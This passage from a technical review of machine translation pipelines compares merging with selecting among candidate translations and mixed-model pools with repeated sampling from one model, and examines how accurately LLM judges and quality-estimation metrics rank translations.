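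### When the candidates differ

Some comparisons look like tests of merging and are really tests of something else. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, trained Qwen3 8B on English-to-Chinese literary translations that a much larger Qwen model had produced in different ways. In one version the large model wrote eight translations and a judge kept the best. In another, it revised its translation repeatedly with one prompt for fluency and one for literary effect, and a third prompt merged the two revisions in each round. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the trained models' translations out of 100:

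| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of eight translations | 63.0 |
| Repeated revision, general prompt | 65.6 |
| Repeated revision for fluency | 65.3 |
| Repeated revision for literary effect | 66.9 |
| Both revisions, merged each round | 67.3 |

In Lin and colleagues' results, merging beat best-of-eight by 4.2 points, but the merged texts had gone through an average of four rounds of feedback and revision, while the eight samples had gone through none. Revision for literary effect alone achieved 3.9 of the 4.2 points, so merging added about 0.3 at most. On a second score from the same judge, which uses no reference translation, merging did slightly worse than revision alone.

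### What would settle the matter

Nobody in these experiments asked people to compare a merged translation with a selected one from the same candidates. Such an experiment would need at least four versions of each text:

| Version | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The best single model's own translation | A pipeline that can't beat this isn't worth running |
| The candidate that a strong judge model selects | It shows what selection achieves with a competent selector |
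| A merged translation by that same judge model | With the same model in both roles, only the method differs |
| That model's revision of the selected candidate alone | It separates the effect of the other drafts from that of a second pass |

The judge should be a strong current model or a good translation quality estimation model. Annotators should see the source text, unlike the judges in Suzuki and colleagues' study, and shouldn't know which method produced each translation. The final comparison shouldn't rely on any metric used in the selection.

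To compare merging with the oracle, the researchers would also need human scores for every candidate. Having one annotator choose the best candidate for each text and a second score it would remove most of the luck that inflates an oracle's score.

The differences in the studies above are small, so detecting them takes a large sample. Suppose the difference between human scores for two versions of the same passage has a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, which seems plausible given how much annotators disagree. An experiment would then need about 800 passages to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average difference of two points, and over 3,000 for a difference of one point.

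This is feasible. With three candidates per passage, annotators would score five texts: the candidates, the merged version and the revised one. The selected candidate and the best single model's translation are already among the three. At the 53.7 seconds per text that Zouhar and colleagues measured, scoring all five texts for 800 passages would take about 60 hours per language pair, or 120 hours with two annotators.

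## Do several models add more than several samples from one?

Suzuki and colleagues collected drafts from three models for each counselling dialogue, but their experiment can't show whether three drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have worked better. Most studies of mixed pools have the same limitation. They compare several calls to several models with one call to the best model, so the pool gets more attempts as well as more variety.

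Different models make different mistakes, which gives a selector more varied candidates, but each weaker model lowers their average quality. According to Chen and colleagues, the result of selection depends on how well the pool covers good translations and how accurately the selector ranks them. A weaker model can improve coverage and still make selection harder.

### When a weaker model pays off

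Suppose model A translates 80 of 100 difficult phrases correctly. A second draft from A mostly repeats the first, correcting five of the 20 mistakes and making five new ones. Model B gets only 70 phrases right, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it is right on 14 of the 20 phrases that A gets wrong and on 56 of the 80 that A gets right.

| Pool | Both drafts right | Only one right | Neither right | Oracle |
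|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts from A | 75 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| One from A, one from B | 56 | 38 | 6 | 94 |

The weaker model raises the oracle by nine phrases. But the judge now faces 38 phrases on which it can go wrong, compared with ten. These are the phrases that the pipeline gets right, depending on how often the judge picks the correct draft when only one is correct:

| Judge picks the correct draft | Two drafts from A | One from A, one from B |
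|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (guessing) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| 60% | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| 80% | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| 100% | 85.0 | 94.0 |

One draft from A gets 80 phrases right with no judge at all. The mixed pool beats that only if the judge is right more than 63 per cent of the time, and it beats two drafts from A only above 68 per cent. If *a* is the number of phrases that only A gets right and *b* the number that only B gets right, adding B to a single draft from A helps when the judge's accuracy *p* satisfies

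p > a / (a + b)

The judge has to do better than always taking A's version. If B got only 40 phrases right, the oracle score would still rise to 88, but the judge would need to be right 86 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever model is right. A judge biased towards the weaker model's style does more damage. In Kanojia and colleagues' pipeline, MetricX gave TranslateGemma a better average score than GPT-5.5 with the organisers' prompt (4.42 against 5.16, where lower is better), and 55 per cent of the selected translations came from open models, which the annotators scored much lower than the closed ones. Kanojia and colleagues roughly estimate that the selected translations would have scored 81 out of 100 instead of 76 if the selector had always kept a draft from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so including the five open models probably lowered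 the score. Annotators did not score a selection made only from repeated drafts by one of the closed models, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini together beat either one sampled several times.

The same trade-off applies to merging. In Wu and colleagues' study of research answers, Claude Opus 5 alone scored 70.5. Choosing the best of the three models' answers to each question would have scored 72.4, so the two weaker models raised the score possible with perfect selection by nearly two points, though some of that is luck in the scoring. The merged answers captured about a quarter of the gain. A simpler version that merged the answers in one call scored 69.1, below Claude alone. Here too, the researchers did not test several answers from Claude.

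### Voting on Kyrgyz translations

The best published case for weak members comes from Kyrgyz, a Turkic language with about 4.5 million speakers and little parallel text for training. Metinov (2026), in *Ensemble Methods for Low-Resource Russian-Kyrgyz Machine Translation*, translated a Russian test set with three sizes of the translation model NLLB and two versions of the language model DeepSeek. For each sentence, a program then compared every pair of translations by spelling:

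similarity = three-character strings found in both ÷ three-character strings found in either

Metinov calls the method majority voting, but it is MBR decoding with this very simple similarity measure.

| System | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| NLLB 3.3B alone | 47.94 |
| NLLB 1.3B alone | 47.34 |
| DeepSeek (basic) alone | 46.73 |
| NLLB 600M alone | 46.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 45.80 |
| Vote among the three NLLB models | 48.22 |
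| Vote among five models | **49.31** |
| Vote among seven models | 49.17 |

Voting among five models gained 1.37 points over the best single model. Voting among the three NLLB models gained only 0.28. The rest came from adding the two DeepSeek models, although both were weaker than the two larger NLLB models. The DeepSeek models supplied the winning translation for only 17 per cent of sentences. Weak models can help even when their own translations rarely win, because their votes also affect which of the stronger models' translations wins.

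Part of the gain may be metric bias, because the vote and chrF++ both reward shared strings of characters. When Metinov filtered out translations with leftover Russian or English words before the vote, the score fell slightly, possibly because the human translations contained such words too. So a higher chrF++ here doesn't always mean a cleaner translation, and no human evaluated the output.

The ensemble used five translations, while the baseline was a single translation from NLLB 3.3B. There was no comparison with a vote among five samples from NLLB 3.3B. The small gain from three related models suggests that such a vote would have gained less than the mixed one, but the mixed pool was also larger than the pool of related models.

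### Checking candidates by translating them back

Kawata, Goto and Ninomiya (2026), in *機械翻訳における多様な候補の多段階洗練と生成的統合* (roughly, "multi-stage refinement and generative integration of diverse candidates in machine translation"), built a longer pipeline for English into Japanese, Chinese and German:

1. GPT-4o, X-ALMA (an open model specialised for translation) and Qwen3 32B each translate the sentence.
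2. GPT-4o edits each draft, with instructions to leave it alone if it is already natural and accurate.
3. GPT-4o translates the drafts back into English, compares the results with the original and rewrites the drafts to remove differences in meaning. It does this three times.
4. GPT-4o reads the three drafts and writes a final translation.

Translating back exposes only some errors. In the German versions of the receptionist's message, the wrong time would come back as "quarter to three", which plainly differs from the source, but the clumsy "Bitte halten Sie die Leitung" would come back as a perfect "Please hold the line".

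Kawata and colleagues used test sets from 2023 and 2024. These are averages over the six combinations of year and language, with xCOMET multiplied by 100:

| Method | Average xCOMET |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one call | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o, then edited by GPT-4o | 86.3 |
| Several GPT-4o drafts, merged by GPT-4o | 85.4 |
| Three models' drafts, edited and merged, without translating back | 87.0 |
| The full pipeline | 86.6 |

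Merging the three models' edited drafts scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than a single GPT-4o call on all six test sets, but it took seven calls instead of one, and BLEU fell on four of the six. There was no human evaluation, so this is modest evidence of a real improvement.

The back-translation step made the merged result worse on five of the six test sets, even though it improved many of the drafts. On the 2024 Japanese texts, it raised the average score of the three drafts by 1.1 points, but the merged translation's score fell from 83.5 to 83.2. Kawata and colleagues blame lost diversity, since one model had rewritten all the drafts in its own style. This is quite likely, because their prompt showed GPT-4o all the candidates each time and told it to use them as references. A team that wants variety from several models should therefore avoid having one model edit all the drafts before merging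 them.

This study also tested a single-model method, GenerateBest, which Farinhas and colleagues had tried with GPT-3.5. It merged several drafts from GPT-4o and scored about 1.6 points below the mixed pool and a point below a single GPT-4o call. But Kawata and colleagues don't report how many drafts it merged, and those drafts had not gone through the editing step. A fairer comparison would edit and merge three GPT-4o drafts in exactly the same way as the mixed ones. Until someone runs it, this result is the closest we have to a direct test on translation, and it favours mixing models.

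The evidence for mixing models is stronger in a related task, finding translation errors. *Beyond Prompts* merged error reports from different models, and also merged repeated reports from one model, varying its randomness or its instructions. Both helped, but merging different models' reports helped more. Three models did better than two, but going to five raised so many false alarms that overall accuracy fell, even though more of the errors were found.

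### Six samples from one strong model

The most careful comparison between several models and several samples from one model used tasks other than translation. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the six different models in Wang and colleagues' layered merging system with six samples from the strongest one, WizardLM, a variant called Self-MoA. Qwen1.5 110B merged the drafts in both versions, and both used six drafting calls and one merging call.

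On the general instructions that Wang and colleagues had used, Self-MoA scored 65.7, the mixed version 59.1, and WizardLM alone 53.1. Self-MoA's score is also higher than the 61.3 that Wang and colleagues had reported for the mixed version. They had also tried taking all the drafts from one model, with less success. Li and colleagues suspect that this earlier test used a weaker model for the drafts.

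Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on general knowledge, program code and competition mathematics, using three small models that were each best at one of the three. Thirteen mixtures all scored lower than six samples from the best model for the task, but this comparison assumes that the user knows which model is best. In a test designed to favour mixing, where questions from all three areas arrived unlabelled, the best mixture beat six samples from the best all-round model by only 0.35 points.

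To measure the trade-off itself, they varied the mixtures and the temperature, which gave about 70 pools per task, and fitted this equation to the results:

accuracy after merging = α · quality + β · diversity + γ

Quality is the average accuracy of the drafts. Diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. Both are measured in standard deviations, so α and β are comparable.

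| Task | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Quality's effect relative to diversity's |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 times |
| Program code | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 times |
| Mathematics | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 times |

Both matter, and quality matters more. The equation explains about 70 to 77 per cent of the variation, so it is a reasonable summary of these tasks. It is less informative about translation, and nobody has fitted it to translations. An exam question has one right answer, while a sentence has many good translations, and a merging model can take one phrase from an otherwise poor draft. A weak draft may therefore be more useful in translation, but a bad phrase is also easier to miss when many translations are acceptable.

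Majority voting on yes-or-no questions gave a similar result. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, found that a vote among different models usually scored between its best and worst members. Asking one model the question in several wordings and taking the majority answer worked better on all three test sets. So one model can supply useful variety if something other than chance makes its answers differ.

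### Translating through a third language

One way to vary the input in translation is to pivot, which means translating the source into a third language and then translating that into the target. A model that translates "hold the line" into German literally, with *Leitung* (a telephone line), might well know that the French say "Ne quittez pas" ("don't leave") on the phone. The French phrase doesn't mention a line, so the model has none to translate literally, and the polite verb form shows that the German needs the polite "you". But the second step uses only the French, so any mistake in the first step carries over.

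Oh, Noh and Jung (2025), in *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation*, built a pipeline on this idea for pairs such as Korean and Italian, which have little parallel text. A small NLLB model with 600 million parameters translates each sentence directly and through three pivot languages. For Korean to Italian, these were English, Spanish and Portuguese. CometKiwi picks the best three of the four candidates, and GPT-4 merges them. To see what the pivots added, Oh and colleagues gave GPT-4 other candidates instead:

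| Candidates for GPT-4 to merge, Korean to Italian | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4 translates alone) | 14.07 | 86.80 |
| From 11 different open models | 14.75 | 86.20 |
| From the same 11 models, plus NLLB's direct translation | 16.08 | 86.22 |
| Four from NLLB, three of them through pivots | 16.66 | 86.82 |

Four candidates from one model beat 11 candidates, one from each of 11 models. But the 11 were general models from about 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters, and the two that Oh and colleagues scored alone were far worse than NLLB at this task. The result shows that one decent translation model beats many poor ones, but it is little evidence of how a pool of good ones would do.

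It's also unclear how much the candidates helped GPT-4. On COMET, the merged translations scored about the same as GPT-4's own. They scored higher on BLEU, partly because Oh and colleagues had trained NLLB on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs from the same collections as the test sentences, and GPT-4 could copy NLLB's wording. Across the four translation directions in their main experiment, merging with the trained model's candidates raised BLEU by an average of 1.5 points over GPT-4 alone. With an NLLB model without this training, the gain was 0.7 points, nearly all of it from Korean to Italian.

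Translating through pivot languages involved the same trade-off as using weaker models. Every pivot gave worse translations on average than translating directly, with 14.8 BLEU through English and 13.1 through Portuguese, against 16.3 directly. When Oh and colleagues used Ukrainian and Croatian as pivots, for which NLLB had less training data, GPT-4's merged translations scored 15.3 BLEU, compared with 16.3 for English and Spanish.

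The four candidates take seven passes through a very small model, which uses almost no compute compared with a call to GPT-4. However, the comparison with GPT-4 given the same number of calls is missing. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4 write five translations and chose among them with MBR. This did not improve the results, but they had set the temperature to zero, so the five were almost the same. They did not have GPT-4 merge several varied drafts of its own, nor did they compare the pivots with ordinary repeated samples from NLLB.

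### Adding a second model of similar strength

Mixing has the best chance when the models are about equally good, because then the second one adds variety without lowering the average much. Li and colleagues tested this on general knowledge with Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both scored about 66 per cent alone. Qwen2 merged six drafts each time:

| Drafts | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|
| Six from Qwen2 | 69.0 |
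| Three from each | 70.7 |
| Six from Llama | 71.3 |

The mixed pool again scored between the two single-model pools. But the best arrangement still used two models, with Llama writing all the drafts and Qwen2 merging them. A team with two good models could therefore try having one write all the drafts and the other merge them before it tries mixing drafts from both.

A second model may be more useful once samples from the first stop adding new ideas. Li and colleagues merged 30 samples from Qwen2 in small batches and then added drafts from another model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about two points, while a coding model five points weaker than Qwen2 lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

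The WMT26 entry by Wu and colleagues at Amsterdam fits this advice by using eight drafts each from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The judge picks the best draft from each model, then compares it with all eight drafts from the other model. Switching models after eight drafts also makes sense because later sequential drafts tend to repeat earlier ones. But Wu and colleagues report no test against 16 drafts from either model alone, so it is unknown whether the second model improved the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the judge, and language models tend to rate their own writing above equally good work by others. This problem doesn't arise when all the drafts come from one model.

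## Can a judge model tell which translation is better?

In the earlier example of a strong model A and a weaker model B, adding B to a single draft from A helped only if the judge picked the better draft more than 63 per cent of the time. The best language models now reach about that accuracy when given two translations side by side. Quality estimation (QE) models, which assess one translation at a time, are much less accurate on the output of current systems.

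### How researchers test a judge

A test needs several translations of each text and human scores for all of them. Suppose annotators rank the receptionist's three candidates A, C, B, from best to worst, while the judge ranks them A, B, C. The judge agrees with the annotators on A against B and on A against C, but not on B against C. Kendall's correlation, written τ, turns this into one number:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33

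A judge that guesses gets a τ of 0 on average. Ties count in the denominator but add nothing to the numerator, so a judge that often declares ties gets a low τ.

A selector uses only the judge's first choice, so researchers also count how often that choice is the annotators' favourite. In the example the two match, even though the judge preferred the translation with the wrong time to the one with the familiar form of "you". With eight candidates, a random guess would pick the favourite 12.5 per cent of the time.

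To detect position bias, researchers show the judge the same pair of translations twice, in opposite orders. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict both times. A judge that always picked the translation shown first would have a consistency of zero. Position fairness is how the verdicts divide between the translation shown first, the one shown second and a tie.

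No judge can agree with every annotator, because annotators disagree with each other. In a study by Gao and colleagues, three annotators compared about 3,200 pairs of Chinese translations. Their agreement on the better translation, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.66 for texts from English and 0.75 for texts from Russian. Their agreement on style was lower, at 0.57 and 0.62 respectively.

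### Voting on every pair

The Amsterdam team's voting method comes from elections. Wu and colleagues trace it to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull, who proposed comparing every pair of candidates and electing the one with the most victories. The team prompts the judge to choose the more accurate and natural of two translations and to ignore their labels, order and length.

Call the verdict S[i, j] when candidate *i* stands first and *j* second. It is 1 if *i* wins, −1 if *i* loses and 0 for a tie. Each candidate's score is

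score(i) = sum over all other candidates *j* of (S[i, j] − S[j, i])

For the receptionist's message, the votes might go like this:

| Shown first | Shown second | Verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A wins | +1 | −1 | |
| B | A | A wins | +1 | −1 | |
| A | C | A wins | +1 | | −1 |
| C | A | tie | 0 | | 0 |
| B | C | C wins | | −1 | +1 |
| C | B | C wins | | −1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **+3** | **−4** | **+1** |

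A judge that always chose the translation shown first would give every candidate a total of zero. Position bias alone therefore can't produce a winner, though it can cancel out a real difference.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on texts from the 2025 WMT competition, 198 from English into Chinese and 200 into Russian. Annotators had scored translations by up to 18 systems. For each text, the researchers drew eight of these at random, which gives 28 pairs. They tried four language models as judges, with and without reasoning, and six QE metrics. These are some of the results, with τ multiplied by 100 and the language models answering without reasoning:

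| | Chinese: τ | Favourite found | Verdict flipped | Russian: τ | Favourite found | Verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.8 | 19.7% | 18.0% | 30.8 | 36.0% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.4 | 20.2% | 13.5% | 30.6 | 36.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.7 | 21.7% | 31.3% | 22.4 | 29.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 20.7% | 51.4% | 15.7 | 32.5% | 48.3% |
| MetricX-24 (largest version) | 2.3 | 18.2% | 0% | 6.4 | 17.5% | 0% |
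| CometKiwi (2023, XL version) | 1.6 | 15.7% | 0% | 4.9 | 16.0% | 0% |
| Guessing | 0 | 12.5% | – | 0 | 12.5% | – |

For Russian, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found the favourite about twice as often as any metric. For Chinese, the strong judges found it in 18 to 22 per cent of texts, depending on whether they reasoned first, and MetricX-24 found it in 18 per cent. With 198 texts, these figures have a margin of error of five or six points, so they don't separate the judges from the best metrics. The τ values, which draw on all 28 pairs per text, do separate them. No metric had a τ above 5.2 for Chinese or 8.6 for Russian.

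A judge with a τ of 22 is still right more often than it is wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash called about 14 per cent of the Chinese pairs ties, so to reach its τ it must have been right on roughly 63 per cent of the others. The figure for Russian is about 67 per cent. Both rates would be slightly higher if the annotators often gave two translations the same score.

The cheaper judges did better than expected from their τ. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on about half the pairs when the order changed, and those votes cancelled out. But when the remaining votes were added up, its first choice was the favourite almost as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Its Spearman correlation, which compares whole rankings, was 35.9 for Russian, against 41.6 for the newer model. Comparing every pair in both orders seems to make up for much of a weak judge's inconsistency.

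Strong judges almost never called a tie themselves. Most of the pairs counted as ties were ones where a judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, since the rates of ties and flipped verdicts are nearly identical for these judges. Reasoning made little difference to the strong judges and made GPT-4o-mini worse.

The human scores in this test are doubtful. In *Beyond Prompts*, professional translators re-marked the errors in English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Based on the errors each group marked, WMT's annotators and the professionals picked the same winner in only 42.7 per cent of pairs, while one professional agreed with two others in 75.3 per cent. WMT's annotators had marked only about an eighth of the errors that the professionals found, so their marks may have left many pairs tied. Wu and colleagues used the annotators' overall scores, which are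 probably more reliable than their marked errors. Still, a judge that misses the annotators' favourite in two-thirds of texts may be better than it looks.

The test is also easier than the judge's job in the team's competition entry. The test's eight candidates came from different systems, some much weaker than others. In the entry, the judge chooses among eight successive drafts by one model. These are probably closer in quality, so the judge may be right less often.

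The way the entry combines its two models could also skew the result. The best draft from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the best from GPT-5.4 each keep the points they won against their own model's drafts, then add points from comparisons with the other model's eight drafts. A draft that beat seven poor ones can start with 14 points, while an equally good draft that narrowly beat seven good ones may start with only a few. This favors the model with the more uneven drafts.

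Wu and colleagues tested their drafting method with GPT-4o-mini and a CometKiwi selector, and separately tested the judge on other systems' translations. They report no quality score for the final two-model system, so their paper supports the choice of judge but doesn't show how much the whole pipeline improves translation quality.

### Scoring one translation at a time

WMT also runs a yearly competition for the automatic scorers themselves. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs and compared metrics, QE models and language models with human annotators. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report two kinds of agreement. One is about which of two systems is better over the whole test set, and the other about which of two translations of the same text is better. These are averages over the 14 language pairs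 with a human translation:

| | What it reads | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | source, translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini, newer prompt) | source, translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | source, translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| chrF | translation, human translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
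| Sentinel-cand | translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two Sentinel metrics help in reading the last column because each is deliberately not given part of the input. Sentinel-src is not given the translation, so it scores all translations of a text the same and is right only when the annotator did so too. Its result suggests that about 19 per cent of the pairs were ties. If so, picking winners at random would score about 0.40. GPT-4.1 was not far above that, and slightly below Sentinel-cand, which is not given the source.

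Claude 4 did worse than chance at telling which translation of a single text was better, although it was nearly the best judge of whole systems. One likely reason is that it often gave two translations the same score out of 100, which counts as a wrong answer whenever the annotator saw a difference. Such ties matter much less when scores are averaged over hundreds of texts. The pairwise prompt used in Amsterdam avoids ties by asking for a winner. But no one has run both methods with the same judge on the same texts, so part of the difference between the two studies may come from the newer models.

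chrF's high place on single texts surprised the organisers, who don't have a full explanation. It is no help to a pipeline without a human translation, and its agreement on systems was 0.15 lower on language pairs where annotators had ranked the human translation poorly.

Metric bias explains some of the trained metrics' weakness. When the organisers removed translation systems that had probably been tuned on such metrics, COMET's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely moved. The 2025 results may already be out of date. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a newer family of translation models, cites the 2026 round's findings, whose title describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators".

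QE scores can also be checked against professional editing. Two native French speakers translated about 6,000 English sentences from Wikipedia by choosing among nine machine translations and correcting them. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, compared each candidate with the final text. DeepSeek-R1 was easily the best of the nine, needing about 12 edits per 100 words to match the final version, against 26 for the next best system. But by average ranking, CometKiwi placed DeepSeek-R1 fifth and NLLB 3.3B, an older translation model, second.

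This is weaker evidence against QE than it sounds. The top five average ranks were all between 4.12 and 4.27, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest CometKiwi score on more sentences than any other system. The averages also seem to include 165 sentences on sensitive topics that DeepSeek-R1 refused to translate, which may have worsened its average rank. The editors could also see each system's name. If they expected DeepSeek-R1 to be best, they may have started from its version more often, which would make the final text resemble it.

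Marmonier and colleagues also found that CometKiwi's scores tracked quality less closely for DeepSeek-R1 (τ of 0.33) than for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest systems (0.53). These figures measure how well the metric identifies the sentences a system translated badly, which is a different task from choosing between two translations of one sentence. They still fit the pattern that QE models detect faults in mediocre translations more easily than small differences between good ones. The researchers suspect that the metrics lack the factual knowledge to check encyclopaedic terms.

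A QE metric can also give a high score to a translation that strays from its source. Gao and colleagues found that ALMA-13B-R, an open translation model, ranked at the top on CometKiwi. When they had DeepSeek-R1 compare six systems on faithfulness alone, ALMA-13B-R ranked second to last.

### Several questions, or several judges

Gao and colleagues try to improve the judge by having it compare two translations separately on faithfulness, fluency and style, then combine the answers into one verdict. Its verdicts matched their annotators' more often than when it was asked a single overall question.

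*Beyond Prompts*, a paper from Yandex, had the judge list errors and added more judges. Its main test used 300 English texts with two Russian translations each, selected because the translations were hard to tell apart. Three professional translators marked every translation. Two of them supplied the answer key, so the third's marks show how closely one expert agrees with others. Each model received two carefully annotated examples before it began.

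In the table, F1 combines the share of expert-marked errors that a judge found with the share of the judge's reported errors that the experts had also marked. The last column is the share of pairs in which the judge's marked errors gave the same winner as the experts'.

| | Experts' errors found | F1 | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
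| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| Three reports, merged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 69.3 |
| Three reports, merged by GPT-5.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| Three reports, merged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 50.7 | 70.0 |

Merging the three models' reports gave the best list of errors, better by this measure than a third expert's. A language model has to do the merging, because two models may mark the same error with different boundaries and severities, and a program can't reconcile these by majority vote. But GPT-5.4, the best single judge on F1, scored lower with its merged report than with the one it had written alone.

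But a selector needs to know which translation is better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone identified it more often than any merged report and almost as often as the third expert. With 300 pairs, its lead over the merged reports could be chance, but the result gives no reason to pay for three judges and a merging step to choose between two translations. Putting both translations in one prompt was a cheaper way to improve some models' accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash went from 68.0 to 73.3 per cent, GPT-5.4 gained about a point and Claude gained nothing.

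The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. An earlier model, GPT-5.2, did worse at finding errors with examples taken from WMT's own annotations than with no examples. Merging also helped less on other data. On English-to-Italian and English-to-Chinese texts with WMT annotations, the merged report scored slightly below a single model's report because it listed many errors that the annotators hadn't marked. Some of those may have been real errors.

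A jury can also vote on one translation instead of comparing several. Norris and Yanishevsky (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, work at the translation company Smartling, which wants to know whether a customer can publish a machine translation without a human editor. They count a text as unpublishable if a linguist found at least one major or critical error in it. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each give a verdict *x*, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns a weight *w* for each:

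probability that the text is publishable = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the jury approves the text if the result exceeds a threshold. They tried three prompts on logistics, IT and media texts. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to publishable and unpublishable texts:

| Prompt | Field | Best single judge | Jury of three |
|---|---|---|---|
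| Estimate the editing effort | Logistics | 0.570 | 0.582 |
| | IT | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| | Media | 0.517 | 0.478 |
| List errors and their severity | Logistics | 0.580 | 0.568 |
| | IT | 0.573 | 0.556 |
| | Media | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Decide whether it is publishable | Logistics | 0.465 | 0.542 |
| | IT | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| | Media | 0.471 | 0.552 |

In Norris and Yanishevsky's results, the jury beat its best member in four of the nine comparisons, tied in two and lost in three, although they conclude that it matches or beats its best member in nearly every condition. It won most clearly with the prompt on which the individual judges did worst. They also argue that the jury corrects its best member's mistakes more often than it adds new ones, but for media texts under the editing-effort prompt it corrected 8.0 per cent of verdicts and turned 17.6 per cent from right to wrong.

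Some of the learned weights are hard to defend. For media texts under the third prompt, the jury rejects a text only when Claude rejects it and Gemini approves it, according to the published weights, so a text that both reject gets through. That rule looks fitted to chance patterns in a few hundred examples. A company copying the method should read the weights before trusting them, and comparing the jury with a plain majority vote would be a sensible check. The study tests a filter for bad translations, and a jury that does this well might still be poor at choosing between two good ones.

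### Judges that favour their own writing

Showing the judge each pair in both orders neutralises position bias, which matters less with newer models. *Beyond Prompts* found no significant effect of order when a model wrote separate error reports on two translations in one prompt. Swapping the order does not reduce a judge's preference for its own translations.

The clearest evidence that judge models favour their own answers comes from outside translation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model favoured its own, including models whose answers the others ranked among the worst. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The comparison with other models is needed because a judge might rank its own answer first simply because it is the best. For the same reason,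 *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent ratings of their quality.

The evidence on translation is less clear-cut. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a translation pipeline with one judge that steers the process and another that only scores the result. In all 12 versions of the pipeline, the steering judge rated the output higher than the scoring judge did, by 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points. The researchers call this self-preference, but the steering judge may be more lenient, and a judge that helps choose the output will tend to score its own choice highly. Either way, a team shouldn't report scores from the judge that steers its pipeline as its results. It also shouldn't rely on a judge's arithmetic, because in 96.4 per cent of cases the judge's overall score differed from the score implied by its own list of errors, by 16 points on average.

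*M-GATE* (2026) found much less bias. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared English sentences with versions that had been translated into another language and back. Only the Google model clearly favoured translations from its own family, and the overall effect was small. Comparing two English sentences is easier than judging a translation, and a judge's preference in style may have less influence on the result.

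*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences. Each model can recognise its own habits of wording and tends to give higher scores to text that has them. These habits are hard to notice in languages with plenty of training data, because models write varied text. When training data is scarce, each model relies on a narrow set of phrases, so its own writing is easier to recognise.

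The Amsterdam team's test on 2025 translations can't show whether Gemini 3.5 Flash favours its own drafts, because the test included none of them. Repeating the last round of votes in the team's competition entry with GPT-5.4 as the judge would show how often the winner depends on which model judges.

### Languages with less training data

Judges are least reliable in the languages where human annotators are hardest to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in languages with little data. Ten papers never compared the judge with human ratings or other correct answers. Others did so only where it was easy. For example, one team built a dialogue judge for five languages but checked it against people only in English. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on models from a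 single family, which increases the risk of self-preference.

Some direct checks are encouraging. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had native speakers score 160 translations in each of five languages and compared their scores with Gemini 3 Flash's. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for French and Indonesian, 0.80 for Ukrainian, 0.74 for Javanese and 0.73 for Khmer. Correlations for the translation metric xCOMET were between 0.27 and 0.62. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning, did no better than Flash.

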